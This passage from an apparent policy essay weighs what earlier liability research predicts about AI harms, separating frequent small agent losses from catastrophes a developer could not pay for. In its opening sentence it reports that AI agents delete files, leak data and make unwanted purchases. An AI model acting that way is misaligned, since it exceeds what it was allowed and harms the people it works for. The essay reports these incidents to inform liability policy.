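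Small, frequent losses are easier to study. Agents delete files, leak data and make unwanted purchases often enough that useful statistics would be available if operators kept comparable logs and had to report them. Replaying incidents, as was done with those of 2026, can also show how well a safeguard works, but not whether liability leads developers to install it.

The older findings are most useful for these ordinary losses, and they help more in predicting the direction of a response than its size. We can reasonably expect operators to take less care when developers pay for everything, staff to add checks that protect themselves, and companies to adopt the cheapest parts of a compliance programme first. AI seems unlikely to change these habits of people and organisations. The evidence gives much less support to general claims that liability would stifle AI or make it safe.

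These studies provide almost no guidance about catastrophes. The damages from a single plane crash or surgical error could not exceed the assets of every company involved. Vitek is the closest example to a developer that cannot pay. When it went bankrupt, victims sued its supplier DuPont, which could afford to spend $40 million defending itself. After a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt a frontier developer, there might be no other company with enough money for victims to sue.
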